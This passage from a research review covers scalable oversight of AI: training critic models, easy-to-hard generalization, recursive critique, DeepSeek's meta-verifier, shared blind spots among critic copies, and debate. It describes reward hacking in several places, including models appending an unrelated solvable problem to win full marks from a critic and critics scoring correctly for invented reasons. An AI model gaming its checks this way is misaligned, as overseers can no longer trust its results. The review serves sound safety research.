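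This could take the training data beyond *A*, the set of flaws people can author, and could include flaws that raters could not have confirmed by reading the code. The developers would still need to decide whether a critique describes the failure the simulator exposed or merely mentions the same component. But they would at least have an answer they knew was wrong and a record of what changed.

Test coverage now limits the method. If the agent breaks something that no test checks, the method discards the bug as if the change were harmless. In Dong's study, for example, an automatic check compared the numbers in scientific reports with their sources. It flagged all 49 reports that were inconsistent with their sources, but none of the 25 in which the same false result appeared in the report, the results file and the log. A language model flagged 23 of those 25. Dong knew the results were false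 because the study had constructed them, but a bug-making system that relied on the automatic check would have discarded them.

Developers could use weaker forms of certification, such as running the program before and after the change and looking for differences. But a difference does not show which version is right, and the original may already have been wrong. They could also accept the inserting model's explanation of why the change is harmful, but then they would be trusting its judgement about a flaw they can't confirm. For a policy analysis or a slow-acting drug, there may be no quick test. So although a model can insert flaws beyond the ability of human authors and readers, developers can use them as reference flaws only where some oracle can certify them.

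### From easier problems to harder ones

Research on the shift to harder outputs began with tasks that people could do in minutes. Saunders and colleagues asked people to list the flaws in short summaries, either unaided or with eight critiques from a model. The model had trained on passages of up to about 2,000 tokens. The passages summarized in this test ran to almost 4,000, and the researchers noticed no loss of quality on the longer passages.

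People given the critiques reported about 50% more flaws. Most of the additional flaws were minor, and people might have accepted false alarms. To check this, the researchers asked the writers of the deliberately misleading summaries to judge the readers' critiques. The writers judged 71% of the assisted readers' critiques valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted readers', so the increase did not come mainly from false alarms. Assisted readers also found the planted flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for unassisted readers.

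This shows that a critic can help people notice flaws they would otherwise miss, even when it has only learned to imitate critiques by people from the same group. It doesn't show that the critic could find flaws those people couldn't confirm. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that the task was not very hard, which left little room for assistance to help.

#### Better critics, better answers

Saunders and colleagues also had five models of different ability critique their own summaries. The better models' summaries were harder to fault, and people found no flaws in over 30% of those from the best models, compared with under 15% for the worst. The better models still wrote helpful critiques of their own flawed summaries more often than the weaker models did, so their skill as critics had grown faster than the difficulty of critiquing their summaries.

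If this pattern continued, critics could keep up as models produced more difficult work. But it was less clear on the artificial tasks, and the researchers saw no strong reason to think it was fundamental. They also did not know whether it would hold if developers trained both the writer and the critic with reinforcement learning. On the summaries, people decided which critiques were helpful, so the result covers only flaws that people could confirm.

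The researchers then measured whether models could detect more flaws than they could explain. A model wrote two answers to a question, and the researchers chose between them in two ways. First, they used the model's own score for how likely each answer was to contain a flaw. Second, they had the model critique both answers and people judge how serious the reported flaws were.

The scores did better than the critiques on summaries and logic puzzles, but worse on addition and reading comprehension. On summaries, the gap stayed about the same as models improved. This is worrying because a larger model might detect more flaws and still leave a similar share unexplained. A more innocent explanation is that a model could score a summary partly by recognising a careless writer's style, without having found any particular flaw.

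#### Evaluators trained on easy mathematics

In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested a clearer shift from easier to harder problems, using competition mathematics problems graded from level 1 to level 5. They trained evaluators, models that score each step of a solution, on levels 1–3 and used them to judge solutions at levels 4–5. When another model produced many solutions to the same problem, weighting the votes by the evaluator's scores gave better answers than a simple majority vote. The improvement was larger on the harder problems.

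They found a similar effect in programming. A model trained only on introductory problems generated 16 solutions to each harder one, and an evaluator with the same restricted training chose among them. The share of problems solved completely rose from 3.3% with a single solution to 10.7% at interview level, and from zero to 3% at competition level. This kind of evaluator only needs to rank the solutions, so it can succeed without being able to explain what is wrong with the bad ones.

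Using the evaluator's scores as a training reward helped much less on hard problems:

| Training data for the evaluator | Accuracy on levels 1–3 | Accuracy on levels 4–5 |
|---|---|---|
| PRM800K, levels 1–3 | 28.2% → 45.4% | 12.2% → 14.9% |
| MetaMath, levels 1–3 | 44.1% → 53.8% | 14.9% → 16.0% |

The table shows a model's accuracy before and after training with PPO. The test set had roughly 270 problems at levels 4–5, so the gains on those problems are about seven more correct answers in the first row and three in the second. With a different training algorithm, rewarding the model on hard problems reduced its accuracy on them to 10.7%. The evaluators retained some skill on harder problems, but they were not a dependable source of reward.

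#### The share of the gap that easy training closes

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, reported a more striking result for models that answer questions. They compared a model's accuracy on hard questions after training on easy questions, after training on hard questions, and with no training for the task. They then calculated

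*(accuracy after easy training − accuracy without training) ÷ (accuracy after hard training − accuracy without training).*

If a model scores 50% without training, 60% after training on hard examples and 58% after training on easy ones, the easy examples gave 80% of the improvement that the hard ones did. In most of the experiments, this figure was between 70% and 100%. For instance, training on high-school science helped models answer college science questions about as much as training on college science did.

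The recovered share began to fall when the difference in difficulty was large. On college questions in science and mathematics, examples from eighth-grade science recovered 74% of the gap, while examples from third-grade science recovered 57%. The recovered share also doesn't show how large the gap is. If hard training adds only two percentage points, recovering 80% of that gain is an improvement of 1.6 points.

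Hase and colleagues found that training on easy examples could work better than training on hard ones if people mislabelled the hard ones twice as often. In their test, this happened once the error rates reached about 10% for easy examples and 20% for hard ones. For critics, this would favour training only on claims that raters had settled. But the experiments measured question answering, so the same trade-off may not hold for critiques.

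#### Learning from a weaker supervisor

Burns and colleagues studied a related problem in *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023). Hase and colleagues describe that work as training a stronger model on labels written by a weaker one. The weaker model stands in for people supervising a model more capable than they are. Sun and colleagues contrast this with their own approach, in which people give reliable supervision on easy tasks and none on hard ones.

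If developers train a critic only on flaws that raters can judge well, it has to generalise from easy flaws to hard ones. If they include flaws that raters often misjudge, it has to learn something better than the ratings it receives. Success at one does not guarantee success at the other, because unreliable ratings can reward the wrong reports.

Hase and colleagues also object to measuring progress from the weaker model's performance. A strong model may already do much better than its weak supervisor without any training for the task, so comparing the two after training credits the training with ability the model already had. The same problem arises when a critic outperforms its raters. ChatGPT caught more inserted bugs than contractors did even before anyone had trained it as a critic.

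### Training critics on problems their models cannot solve

More recently, researchers have trained models to write critiques of difficult reasoning. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Wu and Raghunathan, 2026) starts from the observation that a model may miss an error in a solution but find it when shown a correct solution for comparison. The correct solution helps the critic much as a contractor's bug description helps a rater.

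One copy of the model is given the correct solution. A second copy, which doesn't see the solution, is trained to match the first copy's verdicts and feedback, and is also rewarded when its verdict is right. After training, this critic reads an attempted answer without the correct solution and either accepts it or explains what seems wrong. If the critic doesn't accept the answer, the answering model tries again, for up to 20 rounds.

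Wu and Raghunathan tested this on mathematics problems that Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model, had failed in all 32 attempts. With the trained critic's feedback, the same model eventually solved 5.5% of them, up to twice as many as with an untrained critic. Qwen3-32B, which is four times larger, solved 2.7% without feedback. On science questions about as hard for Qwen3-8B, its accuracy was 1.5% without feedback, 2.1% with an untrained critic, and 21.0% with the trained critic.

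Some of this improvement came from better decisions about which answers to reject. To test the critic's comments separately, Wu and Raghunathan replaced its verdicts with the true ones. On slightly easier problems, an untrained critic's comments raised accuracy by 5.2 percentage points over a message that only said the solution seemed wrong. The trained critic's comments added another 3.2 points. A critic with half as many parameters as the answering model was almost as useful as one of equal size.

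These results show that a critic can help with problems that its underlying model can't solve alone. They are weaker evidence that its skill carries over to problems harder than those it was trained on, because the training set also contained problems that the model had never solved, together with their correct solutions. The critic therefore generalised to new problems of the same difficulty. Those problems were hard for Qwen3-8B, but not necessarily for people.

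#### Proofs that only specialists can judge

Advanced mathematics comes closer to the limits of human raters. In *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 888 proofs written by language models for undergraduate and doctoral-level problems. Experts with PhD-level training checked each proof and separated fatal errors from those that a small correction could fix. The researchers then asked eleven models or model versions to judge the proofs and explain their verdicts.

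DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the best overall score. It accepted 78.1% of the valid proofs and rejected 70.6% of the invalid ones. When the researchers counted a rejection only if the model's explanation matched the experts' findings, its rejection rate for invalid proofs fell to 55.8%. Across all the models, this requirement lowered that rate by an average of 12.3 percentage points.

Saunders and colleagues had found a similar difference between recognising a bad answer and explaining it. The cause may not be the same, because a model can reject an invalid proof for a reason unrelated to the actual error. The effect on a human rater is similar, though, because the critic correctly warns her that the answer is bad but directs her to the wrong part of it.

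Kong and colleagues also trained a critic for this task, using about 2,000 expert annotations and 1,200 repaired proofs. They rewarded it for correct verdicts and for explanations that agreed with the experts. On 94 proofs kept out of training, the original model had a balanced score of 61.5, where 100 would mean classifying every proof correctly. The trained critic scored 79.1, or 82.1 when it read each proof eight separate times and accepted only those it approved every time. GPT-5.5 scored 70.6.

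Rewarding explanations seems to have helped. A critic rewarded for both its verdicts and its explanations correctly rejected 72.1% of invalid proofs, compared with 67.3% for one rewarded only for verdicts. This is encouraging evidence that practice at finding errors carries over to unseen proofs. But the training proofs came from the same benchmark as the test proofs, and experts had annotated them at the same level of difficulty. The experiment did not test whether a critic trained on undergraduate proofs would find errors in doctoral ones.

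### Drawing out what the model already has

Hase and colleagues propose that easy examples mainly draw out knowledge and skills the model acquired in pre-training, and that this works across levels of difficulty. They reason that ten third-grade science questions cannot teach a model college chemistry. Researchers often call this drawing out of existing abilities elicitation.

The hypothesis fits several other results. Mahmud asked reviewers to write their reasoning before their verdict instead of after it. Combined with an instruction to trace the circuit step by step, this raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 70% to 86%. Without that instruction, putting the reasoning first raised the accuracy of three models by an average of 8 percentage points, with no further training in Verilog. In 15 cases with the original format, a model had given one verdict and then written reasoning that led to the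 opposite one.

Dong found that the auditor flagged 25 of 56 defective functions in a single reading, up from 10, when one added sentence told it to look for behaviour the visible tests did not cover. This is weaker evidence for elicitation, because the auditor may also have become more likely to flag any function. It flagged more correct functions too, although that increase was small enough to be due to chance.

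If elicitation explains most of a critic's improvement, training on confirmable flaws could carry over well to harder flaws that the underlying model can already detect, and adding harder training examples might make little difference. A critic built from a more capable model should also be more capable, even if the raters stay the same. Consistent with that, Kong and colleagues found that models that wrote better proofs of doctoral-level problems were generally better at rejecting invalid proofs of the same problems, with a rank correlation of 0.78. However, the correlation covers only eleven models and versions, and models that wrote better proofs were not reliably better critics overall, partly because some rejected too many valid proofs.

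Kong and colleagues conclude that avoiding an error while writing does not necessarily enable a model to detect it while reviewing. GPT-5.5 made few reasoning errors in its own proofs compared with a weaker model, but it overlooked many such errors in proofs by others. The model might already have the knowledge to detect these errors, which better training could draw out, or reviewing might require a partly separate skill that it still has to learn.

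#### When the knowledge is missing

Elicitation cannot give a model knowledge it lacks. Suppose the critic's underlying model has never learned that `abspath` does not resolve symbolic links. Training it on text-comparison bugs may make it review path checks more carefully, but won't enable it to work out that links are a problem. It needs new information, perhaps from Python's documentation or from running the function on a path that contains a link.

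The same applies to the upgrade failure if the model can't work out how the components interact. It might succeed with more time to reason, a simulator, or further training on distributed systems. These all increase what the model can work out, unlike training that only changes what it reports. McAleese and colleagues' critics may have reached such a limit on hard competition problems, where they could not spot the bugs.

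Missing knowledge can also lead to false alarms. Mahmud read the model reviewers' objections to correct circuits and found that some misapplied Verilog rules and others cited requirements that were not in the specification. A critic that has learned to produce plausible objections may keep producing them beyond the limit of its understanding. Raters can catch false alarms about a small circuit by simulating it, but they may have no such check for the storage service.

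We cannot always tell whether training has drawn out an existing ability or taught a new one. Wu and Raghunathan supplied correct solutions, and Kong and colleagues supplied thousands of expert judgements and repaired proofs. Either could have given the model information it lacked. The difference matters because developers can supply such information only for problems that a person or machine has already solved.

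### Every hard test had an answer key

To measure how well a model does on hard problems, researchers need to know the right answers. In all of the studies of harder problems, those answers came from people or from a source of ground truth that people had established:

| Study | Difficult material | Source of the right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Saunders and colleagues | Misleading summaries of longer passages | The people who planted the flaws |
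| Sun and colleagues | Level 4–5 mathematics and harder programming problems | Answer keys and test suites |
| Hase and colleagues | College science and multi-step reasoning | Answers that came with the question sets |
| Wu and Raghunathan | Problems that a small model rarely or never solved | Reference solutions |
| Kong and colleagues | Undergraduate and doctoral-level proofs | Experts with PhD-level training |

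A problem can have an answer key and still be too hard for a particular rater to check. Few contractors could check a doctoral-level proof in fifty minutes. If a critic trained only on their ratings could find fatal errors in such proofs, and specialists later confirmed those errors, its skill would have carried over to problems its raters couldn't check. None of these studies tested quite that, but the results from Sun and colleagues' evaluators and Hase and colleagues' question-answering models make such carryover plausible when the difference in difficulty is moderate.

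The answer keys don't help distinguish full reporting from acceptable reporting, even when the raters are experts. Hase and colleagues suggest that training on easy questions encourages a model to rely on an internal representation of whether a statement is true, which would apply equally to easy and hard questions. But a model that relied on what experts would say would give the same answers to college exam questions as one that relied on the truth.

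Questions with known answers may also be unusually favourable to the models, because people have often written about them and pre-training is more likely to have covered the relevant knowledge. Hase and colleagues could not rule out that their models had seen the test questions before. They warn that their results may not extend to unsolved scientific questions, where almost no amount of human effort produces reliable labels. The fall from 74% to 57% came from widening the gap by five school years, but we have no similar scale for estimating how far the upgrade failure lies beyond what the raters could confirm.

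## Critiques of critiques

An engineer who cannot confirm the critic's report on the storage service could ask another critic to check the report. If she cannot follow that critic's reasoning either, she could ask for a critique of it, and continue until she reaches a dispute she can settle. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, propose that judging a critique is easier than writing one, that judging a critique of a critique is easier still, and that the pattern continues at higher levels. If so, a person could supervise work far beyond their own ability by judging only the last critique in the chain.

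The small file function shows how this might work. The critic writes that "/safedir-old/salaries.txt" would pass the path check. Another model objects that the function compares the path with "/safedir/", and that the final slash excludes sibling folders. A third model replies that the code contains no such slash. The rater then only has to check one string, whereas the critic had to consider every way the function might fail. Wen, Lou and colleagues make a similar point about long mathematical proofs, where a critique has already picked out the steps that matter. They also compare the method to company managers assessing their subordinates' assessments instead of reviewing the details themselves.

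Disputes do not always narrow like this. In the upgrade failure, the dispute might still be about how forty components interact when it reaches the last model in the chain. The comparison with managers also suggests a weakness, since a manager who reads only reports will not learn of a problem that every report omits.

### Are critiques of critiques easier for people?

Wen, Lou and colleagues first tested the idea without any AI. They recruited 32 annotators with bachelor's degrees and set 64 multiple-choice questions in each of five subjects. Some annotators answered a question and explained their reasoning. Others read two of these answers, wrote a critique and chose an answer of their own. At the next level, an annotator read two critiques and also chose an answer. The researchers assigned annotators to levels at random and allowed up to 20 minutes for each question.

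In school mathematics, annotators' accuracy rose from 66% for answers to 83% for critiques and 91% for critiques of critiques. They became more confident at each level and took about 15 minutes at each. In English reading, accuracy rose more slowly, but the time fell from about 18 minutes to 16.

These gains are partly due to the extra work behind each judgement. A second-level critique draws on two answers and two critiques, so the researchers counted it as five units of effort. They compared it with majority votes among answers, and among critiques, that took the same total effort:

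| Subject | Answer | Critique | Second-level critique | Best vote at equal effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.11% | 58.13% | 60.94% | 60.78% |
| School mathematics | 66.29% | 82.50% | 90.62% | 86.61% |
| Chinese reading | 71.56% | 78.65% | 84.38% | 84.38% |
| Visual puzzles | 65.00% | 75.00% | 79.69% | 78.12% |
| Civil service reasoning | 69.69% | 84.38% | 85.94% | 84.90% |

Each question is worth about 1.6 percentage points, so second-level critiques beat the best vote by between two and three questions in mathematics and by at most one elsewhere. They never did worse than voting, which is mildly encouraging, but most of the improvement could have come from pooling more people's work.

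The researchers tried a third level in two subjects. It reached 67.19% in English, against 63.28% for the best vote at equal effort, and 93.75% in mathematics, against 91.15%. Those leads amount to two or three questions in English and fewer than two in mathematics, which chance could easily produce.

The scores also measure something slightly different from what the hypothesis is about. An annotator scored a point for choosing the right answer to the exam question, whether or not she had judged the critiques correctly. At every level she could see the question, the original answers and all the earlier critiques, so she could ignore the critiques and work out the answer herself. An engineer judging a dispute about the storage service could not do this.

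### When a model writes the critiques

Wen, Lou and colleagues then chose harder questions, on which Qwen2.5 models were more accurate than the annotators. A model wrote the answers and the lower-level critiques, and a person made only the final judgement. The table gives the share of questions that people got right:

| Subject and model | Unaided | Judging answers | Judging critiques | Judging second-level critiques |
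|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7B | 43.75% | 53.12% | 56.25% | 54.69% |
| Mathematics, 72B | 43.75% | 68.75% | 70.31% | 65.62% |
| English, 7B | 34.38% | 59.38% | 67.19% | 64.06% |
| English, 72B | 34.38% | 67.19% | 64.06% | 71.88% |

People did much better with the models' help than alone, but most of the gain came from reading the answers. The last step lowered accuracy by one to three questions in three of the four settings and raised it by five in the fourth. These results give no sign that judgement keeps getting easier at higher levels.

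Some of the gain may also come from copying a better-informed model. In English, the 72B model answered 65.62% of questions correctly, one question fewer than the people who read its answers. But people who judged the 7B model's mathematics answers beat those answers by seven percentage points, so they must have done more than copy. The researchers report no voting baseline for these experiments.

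They also discarded questions that a model always got right or always got wrong, because its answers would be too uniform to compare. That is reasonable for studying how people choose between answers, but it removes the questions the model always got wrong, where a supervisor most needs help from a critique.

When models performed every role, critiques often failed to improve on the first answers. On harder questions, Qwen2.5-14B reached the right answer 98.4% of the time when shown two right answers, 55.5% when shown one right and one wrong, and 1.1% when shown two wrong. It did little better at higher levels of critique, reaching the right answer 1.6% of the time when given two wrong critiques and 1.3% at the third level. Gemma 2 9B recovered from two wrong answers more often, 13.6% of the time, but its rate fell to 4.8% and then 2.7% at the next two levels.

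These models were small and had no training in critiquing critiques, so the results may be weak evidence of what a stronger, specially trained model could do. But they show that adding levels of critique is not a safeguard by itself. If every critic in the chain tends to accept the same mistake, the person at the end will likely receive a unanimous but wrong recommendation.

### Training a critic to give real reasons

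Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, used a second critic to train the first. Their critic, built at the Chinese company DeepSeek, reads a mathematical proof, lists the problems it finds and gives the proof a score. A complete and rigorous proof should score 1, a proof with minor errors or omitted details 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error 0. Mathematical experts had already scored the training proofs. As long as the critic kept to the required format, its reward was

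*1 − |critic's score − experts' score|.*

A critic can earn this reward without finding the real error. Suppose a proof fails because step 7 divides by a number that could be zero. The critic instead flags step 3, which is sound, and scores the proof 0. Its score matches the experts' score, so it gets the full reward of 1 even though the error it reported doesn't exist.

To close the loophole, the researchers had experts rate the critic's analyses, again as 0, 0.5 or 1, based on whether the reported problems existed and whether they justified the score. The researchers then trained a *meta-verifier*, a model that rates analyses in the same way, and multiplied the critic's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. If the meta-verifier detects that step 3 is sound, it rates the analysis 0 and the critic's reward falls from 1 to 0.

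On proofs not used in training, the average rating of the critic's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, but its accuracy in predicting the experts' scores did not change. The critic apparently learned to give better reasons for its verdicts without getting better at telling good proofs from bad ones.

The ratings of 0.85 and 0.96 both come from the meta-verifier, and the critic was trained to get high ratings from it. Some increase was therefore expected, and it is unclear how much of it came from unsound analyses that the meta-verifier rated highly. Ratings by experts who had not seen the meta-verifier's verdicts would be better evidence.

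Shao and colleagues argue that checking reported problems is easier than finding them, and that models need less training data to learn it. Kong and colleagues show how easy checking can be when a model has an expert's analysis for reference. When gpt-oss-120b compared critics' explanations with experts' analyses of the same proofs, its ratings agreed with the experts' own assessments 96.7% of the time. As a critic without those analyses, the same model rejected only 38.7% of invalid proofs. DeepSeek's meta-verifier has a harder task than checking against a reference, because it judges an analysis without an expert's analysis for comparison.

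### What a critique leaves out

DeepSeek's instructions require its meta-verifier to accept an analysis's treatment of errors as reasonable if the analysis reports none, "even if there are obvious errors" in the proof. This division of labour is sensible while experts score the proofs. A critic that overlooks a fatal error then loses reward for giving the wrong score, so the meta-verifier only has to catch invented problems.

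But the rule also shows the main limit of critiques of critiques. Judging a critique shows whether the reported flaws are real, not whether the critic missed others, just as when people confirm bugs themselves. Adding more levels of critique does not change this. If a second critic confirms three reported bugs in the storage service, a third can check the second's reasoning about those three, but this does not help anyone find a fourth bug.

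*More Criticism Does Not Make a Better Review* (2026) found a similar pattern in reviews of scientific papers. It tested a system that revises AI-written reviews, and revision made them more precise without improving their recall. Revision reduced major unwarranted criticism by 7.4 percentage points and removed an average of 4.7 concerns per paper. The share of genuine issues that the reviews covered hardly changed, falling by 0.3 points (95% confidence interval −1.1 to +0.5).

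Developers could ask the second critic to look for omissions as well. To find them, it would have to search the original answer, the task that was too hard for the person. It may do this well, perhaps by starting from the first critique. But it would then be doing the first critic's job, so the argument that each level is easier than the one below would no longer apply. Developers can also reward a rival model for exposing what a critic left out, as in debate.

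People who judge a critique are also tempted to consider only what it mentions. In a very small trial, *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) had four people supervise an AI-written critique of a conference paper. All four found this easier than writing a full review. They rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6, whereas its original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The closer agreement may mean that the critique was fair and helpful, or that reading the same critique led all four to consider the same strengths and weaknesses and overlook the same others.

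### Using many critics to catch omissions

A more direct way to reduce omissions is to run the critic many times. Its output varies, so it may find a flaw in one run that it missed in another. Developers then have to decide how many times the critic must report a flaw before they reject the answer.

*Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang et al., 2025) found that majority voting hardly helped a model detect errors in proofs, but rejecting a proof after a single objection helped steadily. To see why, suppose 16 critics read a proof independently, and each has a 30% chance of finding its flaw. There is only about a 2.6% chance that a majority of at least nine will find it, but a 99.7% chance that at least one will.

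Using many critics improves recall but produces more false alarms. If each of the 16 critics wrongly objects to 5% of sound proofs, and their errors are independent, at least one will object to a given sound proof 56% of the time. A meta-verifier can restore some of the lost precision by discarding objections that don't hold up.

#### Labelling proofs without experts

Shao and colleagues combined the two to label new training proofs automatically:

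1. The critic analyses each proof many times.
2. The meta-verifier assesses every analysis that reports a problem several times, and an analysis counts as valid if most of these assessments support it.
3. If enough valid analyses agree on the lowest score that any analysis gave, the proof receives that score.
4. If no analysis reports a problem that the meta-verifier accepts, the proof receives a 1.
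5. The researchers discard the remaining proofs or send them to experts.

This procedure replaced human annotators entirely in the last two rounds of training. It let the critic keep learning as the proofs became harder and their errors subtler, when expert labelling would have been slow. Shao and colleagues say that the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgements in quality checks, but they give no figures.

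The fourth step labels a proof correct when the critics find no problem, so a flawed proof gets a perfect label if every copy of the critic overlooks its errors. The experts' scores used earlier did penalize the critic for overlooking errors.

#### Voting compared with a second critique

*ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) compared having a model critique its own check with having it repeat the check independently. The model checked each step of about 64,000 solutions to mathematics problems without access to the correct answers. In one version, it checked each solution 16 times and took a majority vote on every step. In another, it checked each solution once, critiqued that check and merged the two. The instructions for the critique covered both missed mistakes and false alarms. The researchers then trained a smaller critic on the labels from each method and tested it on 3,400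 solutions that experts had annotated.

| Source of training labels | Balanced score, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| One check | 63.9 |
| One check, then a critique of it | 65.8 |
| One check by a model given the correct answer | 66.4 |
| 16 checks with a vote on each step | 67.5 |

The balanced score measures how well a critic both locates errors and accepts sound solutions. Critiquing the check improved this score, but voting among 16 checks improved it more. Voting had an advantage, because 16 checks take much more computing than a check, a critique and a merger. Still, the result suggests that another level of critique may not be the best use of spare computing.

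Labels from voting even beat labels from a model that was given the correct answer. Rahman and colleagues found that having the answer could lead the model to approve bad steps in solutions that ended correctly and reject good steps in solutions that ended incorrectly. They also labelled 788 steps themselves without seeing the automatic labels. Labels from voting matched theirs on 89% of steps, compared with 76% for labels from a single check.

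The benefit of voting here is consistent with Huang and colleagues' result. Rahman and colleagues measured how well a critic learned from the votes, and voting can improve training labels by removing random mistakes, even though it will still reject a flaw that only a minority of checks detect.

### When every copy has the same blind spot

DeepSeek's most intensive search for proofs stops early only when a proof passes 64 analyses. If each critic independently had a 30% chance of finding a particular flaw, the chance that all 64 would miss it would be

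*0.7⁶⁴ ≈ 0.00000000012,*

or about 1 in 10 billion. On those assumptions, a proof that passed would be almost certain not to contain the flaw.

The critics, however, are copies of one model. They may all lack the same piece of knowledge or find the same bad argument convincing. Suppose that 5% of flaws are invisible to every copy, and that each copy has an independent 30% chance of finding any other flaw:

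| Number of critics | Flaws missed if none are invisible | Flaws missed if 5% are invisible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 71.5% |
| 8 | 5.8% | 10.5% |
| 16 | 0.3% | 5.3% |
| 64 | About 1 in 10 billion | 5.0% |

The two cases are almost indistinguishable with one critic, but with 64, the first calculation is wrong by a factor of several hundred million. Running a thousand more copies would not help. The developers also cannot estimate the 5% from the critics' reports, because invisible flaws never appear in them.

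Results from Kong and colleagues' trained critic suggest that copies share many of their mistakes. The critic rejected 77.0% of invalid proofs in a single reading. If all readings were independent and all flaws equally easy to find, eight readings would miss fewer than one invalid proof in 100,000, but 15% passed all eight. The critic's mistakes about valid proofs overlapped too. It accepted 81.4% of valid proofs in a single reading, so only about 19% should have passed eight independent readings, but 79.4% did.

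The 15% is not an estimate of how many flaws the critic could never find, because a critic that finds a subtle error once in fifty readings will usually miss it in eight, and the experts may have mislabelled some proofs. The test also used only 94 proofs. Still, the result shows that a calculation that assumes the readings are independent can be badly wrong, even with a critic trained specifically for the task.

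#### Changing how the critic reads

Critics may miss a flaw only because of how they read the answer. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, had a model rewrite each proof as short modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument. The model then checked each module separately, assuming the results that module relied on were correct. The researchers repeated the process up to eight times.

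On competition proofs, the method found about 90% of the faulty steps, about the same as reading the whole proof. On 100 research papers containing 109 errors their authors later disclosed, it found substantially more errors than ordinary reading. The model had no extra training, so it could already find some of the errors it had been missing when it had less to read at a time. Critics that read differently may therefore share fewer blind spots than identical copies do.

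Even so, like the recall test of the Codex reviewer, this one gave no credit for real errors that people had not already recognised.

#### How training can preserve a blind spot

Automatic labelling can make a shared blind spot worse. Suppose a proof contains a fatal error that every copy misses, so the procedure labels it 1. If a critic notices the error in the next round of training and scores the proof 0, its reward is 1 − |0 − 1| = 0, while a critic that misses the error and scores the proof 1 gets a reward of 1. Training then discourages the critic from reporting a real error, just as it does when a human rater rejects a flaw she cannot confirm.

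DeepSeek also trains the proof-writing model to score well with the critic. Suppose 40 of every 100 proofs are flawed, and the critic can't detect the flaws in two of them. If the proof-writing model learns to avoid every flaw the critic can detect, and nothing else changes, 98 proofs will be sound. This would be a large improvement, but the critic would go from missing one in twenty flawed proofs to missing all of them.

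Rahman and colleagues saw an extreme case when they rewarded a model for agreeing with itself. The model answered each problem 16 times and earned reward for matching its most common answer. At first it improved about as much as a model rewarded for correct answers. After 150 training steps its performance collapsed, because it had learned to give the same wrong answer every time.

A critic trained beforehand on the step-by-step votes gave a much better reward. A model trained with it averaged 47.4% on six mathematics tests, compared with 43.9% for a model rewarded for matching known answers. But until the researchers added strict formatting rules, models learned to append an unrelated problem they could solve, and the critic gave full marks for that solution. The rewards looked perfect while accuracy on the tests fell almost to zero. The researchers could recognise the failure because the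 tests had answer keys.

#### What the experts' checks establish

The best evidence that DeepSeek's critics did not share a serious blind spot comes from mathematicians who graded the final proofs. The model attempted 24 problems from three recent competitions and, according to the experts, fully solved 20. The proofs of those 20 had passed all 64 analyses. On the other problems, the model had usually identified the real faults in its own proofs. If the critics had often agreed that badly flawed proofs were correct, the experts should have found serious flaws in some proofs with perfect scores.

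That supports trusting critics on competition problems when they all agree. But the sample is small, and these problems are unusually well suited to expert grading because they have known solutions and a tradition of careful marking.

Experts can also miss errors. Huang and colleagues examined proofs that human annotators had marked as correct but models had rejected. Eight of ten rejections by Gemini 3 Pro Preview identified a critical error that the annotators had overlooked. GPT-5 identified critical errors in nine of twenty cases and minor but real faults in another nine. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a much weaker model, found one critical error in twenty cases, and its objections were nonsense in eighteen. The sample included only cases where model and annotator disagreed, so it does not show how often experts are wrong overall.

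In each of these cases, the researchers could recognise the error once a model had pointed it out, so it lay within their confirmation limit. Such checks can correct an expert's oversight only when at least one critic reports it. If the experts and all the critics miss an error, everyone gives the proof a perfect score and nobody has a reason to look at it again.

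## Debate between models

Developers can reward a model for showing that a proof is wrong, which gives it a reason to recheck even a proof that everyone has approved. In a debate, one model defends an answer and another criticises it, and they reply to each other until a judge decides which of them is right. The verdict sets both rewards, and whatever one model gains, the other loses. The critic therefore has a reason to look for fatal errors, since missing one means giving up a win, and to avoid inventing errors, which the defender can easily rebut.

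Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training models through debate. In their basic version, two models answer the same question and then take turns making short statements to a human judge. The proposal depends on their claim that in debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat whether this holds in a given setting as an empirical question.

### A short debate about a flawed proof

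Suppose a model claims that multiplying the first few primes together and adding 1 always gives a prime. Its proof is that dividing the result by any of those primes leaves a remainder of 1, so none of them is a factor, and a number with no smaller prime factors is prime. The first five results (3, 7, 31, 211 and 2,311) are prime.

The critic objects that the proof rules out only the primes in the product, and that the result might have a larger prime factor. The defender replies that any number that isn't prime has a prime factor no larger than its square root, and that the product already includes every prime up to that size. The first claim is true, so a judge might well side with the defender. The critic answers that the second is false. Multiplying the primes up to 13 and adding 1 gives 30,031, whose square root is about 173. The critic points out that 30,031 is 59 × 509, so the judge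 now only has to check that multiplication.

A stronger critic would have opened with that multiplication, and one critique would have been enough. Debate needs more rounds when no evidence short enough for the judge to check would settle the question by itself. Irving and colleagues give the example of counting primes. Suppose the defender claims that there are 169 primes below 1,000, when there are 168. The rules require it to split the count, so it claims 95 below 500 and 74 above. The critic knows that the second figure should be 73 and challenges it. The defender splits that range at 750, the critic again challenges the half with the wrong count, and after at most ten splits they disagree about a single number, perhaps 989. The judge checks that 23 × 43 = 989, so it is not prime. Apart from that, she only has to check that the defender's counts add up at each split.

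A dispute over software could narrow in the same way. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which a critic says a function in a large code change returns the wrong value for a certain input. The defender traces the function step by step, the critic disputes one call to a software library, and the defender cites the library's documentation. The critic replies that the company runs a different version of the library. The judge can check which version the company runs without understanding the code change.

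Debates stay short because they follow only one line of argument. In an example from Irving and colleagues, one debater recommends Alaska for a holiday and the other Bali. If the first then switches to Hawaii, it loses because it has not answered the case for Bali over Alaska.

### What more rounds add in theory

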